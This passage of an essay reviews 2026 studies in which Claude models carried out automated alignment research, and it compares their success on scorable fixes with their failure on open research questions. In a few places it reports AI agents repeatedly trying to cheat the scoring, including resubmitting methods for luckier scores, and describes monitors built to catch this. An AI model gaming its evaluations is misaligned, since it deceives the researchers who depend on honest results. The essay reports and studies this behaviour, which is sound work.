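Experiments in 2026 show fairly clearly that AI systems can improve a safety score. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an early case from Anthropic. The task was to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements of which answers were better. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

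The best method worked much less well in other settings. It scored 0.94 on a mathematics task but 0.47 on a programming task, and it made no statistically significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic sold. The AI systems doing the research also repeatedly tried to cheat the scoring.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August. It covered ten faults that public tests already measure, such as deceiving people, flattering them and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel to fix the fault in a small open model. Each copy proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The copy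 then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The copies shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The cheating monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an AI had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score.

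Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt each and couldn't revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability. An AI researcher was still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human one.

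In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test was more realistic than those on small models, though Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit.

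Anthropic announced the study in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a title that omits an important qualifier, "well-characterized." Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a test can show whether a fix works, and they contrast them with ELK, where no such test exists. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI could finish the research that critics call neglected.

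Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. This is some evidence that a few hours of human thought add little to a handoff when an AI can easily test hundreds of ideas.

But all 60 runs could draw on years of published human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. They made this comparison only once, so the drop could be noise. Of the AI's methods for reducing flattery, 98% built on one approach from a 2023 paper. If future AI systems do research this way, earlier human work will guide them, as Nesov hopes, but a mistaken theory that dominates the field could guide them just as strongly, as Charbel-Raphaël fears.

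### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions whose answers no program could score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Claude had six days to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6.

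The papers received scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The AI had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses resembled those the human authors started with, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and quickly abandoned them. On the personality question, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of that kind could work.

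This is a bad sign for handing slow research to AI, because such research usually involves problems that many attempts have already failed to solve. An AI that treats a few failed experiments as proof of impossibility would quickly abandon most of agent foundations. When the AI reviewed its own drafts, it found many of the faults that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance, but it responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

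OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the second question in much the same way, except that it used its whole budget in just over two days. So the problem wasn't limited to one model or its software. Two questions are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The AI also had days to work on questions that had taken the authors months.

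Results from October came from more agents and support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked AI agents to write follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 submissions. Only 21 passed the first stage of grading, which checked, for example, whether the reported numbers came from actual results, and none passed all three stages. A submission had to meet every criterion that counted, so some of the failures may still contain useful work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and completed five papers, which AI reviewers rated at or near workshop quality but low in novelty.

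### Is scoring what makes the difference?

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in the Chen study and failed in the Kirgis study, so a lack of general ability can't explain the contrast. A natural explanation is that attempts were easier to score in the Chen study. When a program can score each attempt within the hour, an AI can recover from poor judgement by trying again, but on an open question it has to decide for itself whether an idea deserves more work.

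But the two studies differ in other ways. The first reported the best of many short attempts at improving a known kind of training, while the second graded one long attempt at a new contribution. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which collects 100 research tasks, shows why these differences are hard to separate. Thirty of its tasks have a measurable target, and all of them are fairly incremental or methodological. The other 70 include every task that involves explaining a mechanism or overturning a consensus. The benchmark therefore reports the two groups separately and doesn't compare them. AI might be weak at original work even if someone found a way to score it.

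Under either explanation, the current evidence that AI systems could take over research from people is weakest for slow research, which most needs such a handoff. Stronger evidence supports a different reason to choose slow work. If AI researchers will soon do quick, measurable projects for a few dollars an hour, a person who does one adds less. In the two-project example, halving the quick project's value lowers it to 0.21 at a two-year median, below the slow project's value of 0.31 without a handoff.

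Newer models may change these results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. A more direct test of Nesov's argument would be to give one group of AI systems several years of notes from an unfinished theoretical programme and another group only the research question. If specialists couldn't tell which group's papers were better, *h* would be close to zero for that programme, at least with the models tested.
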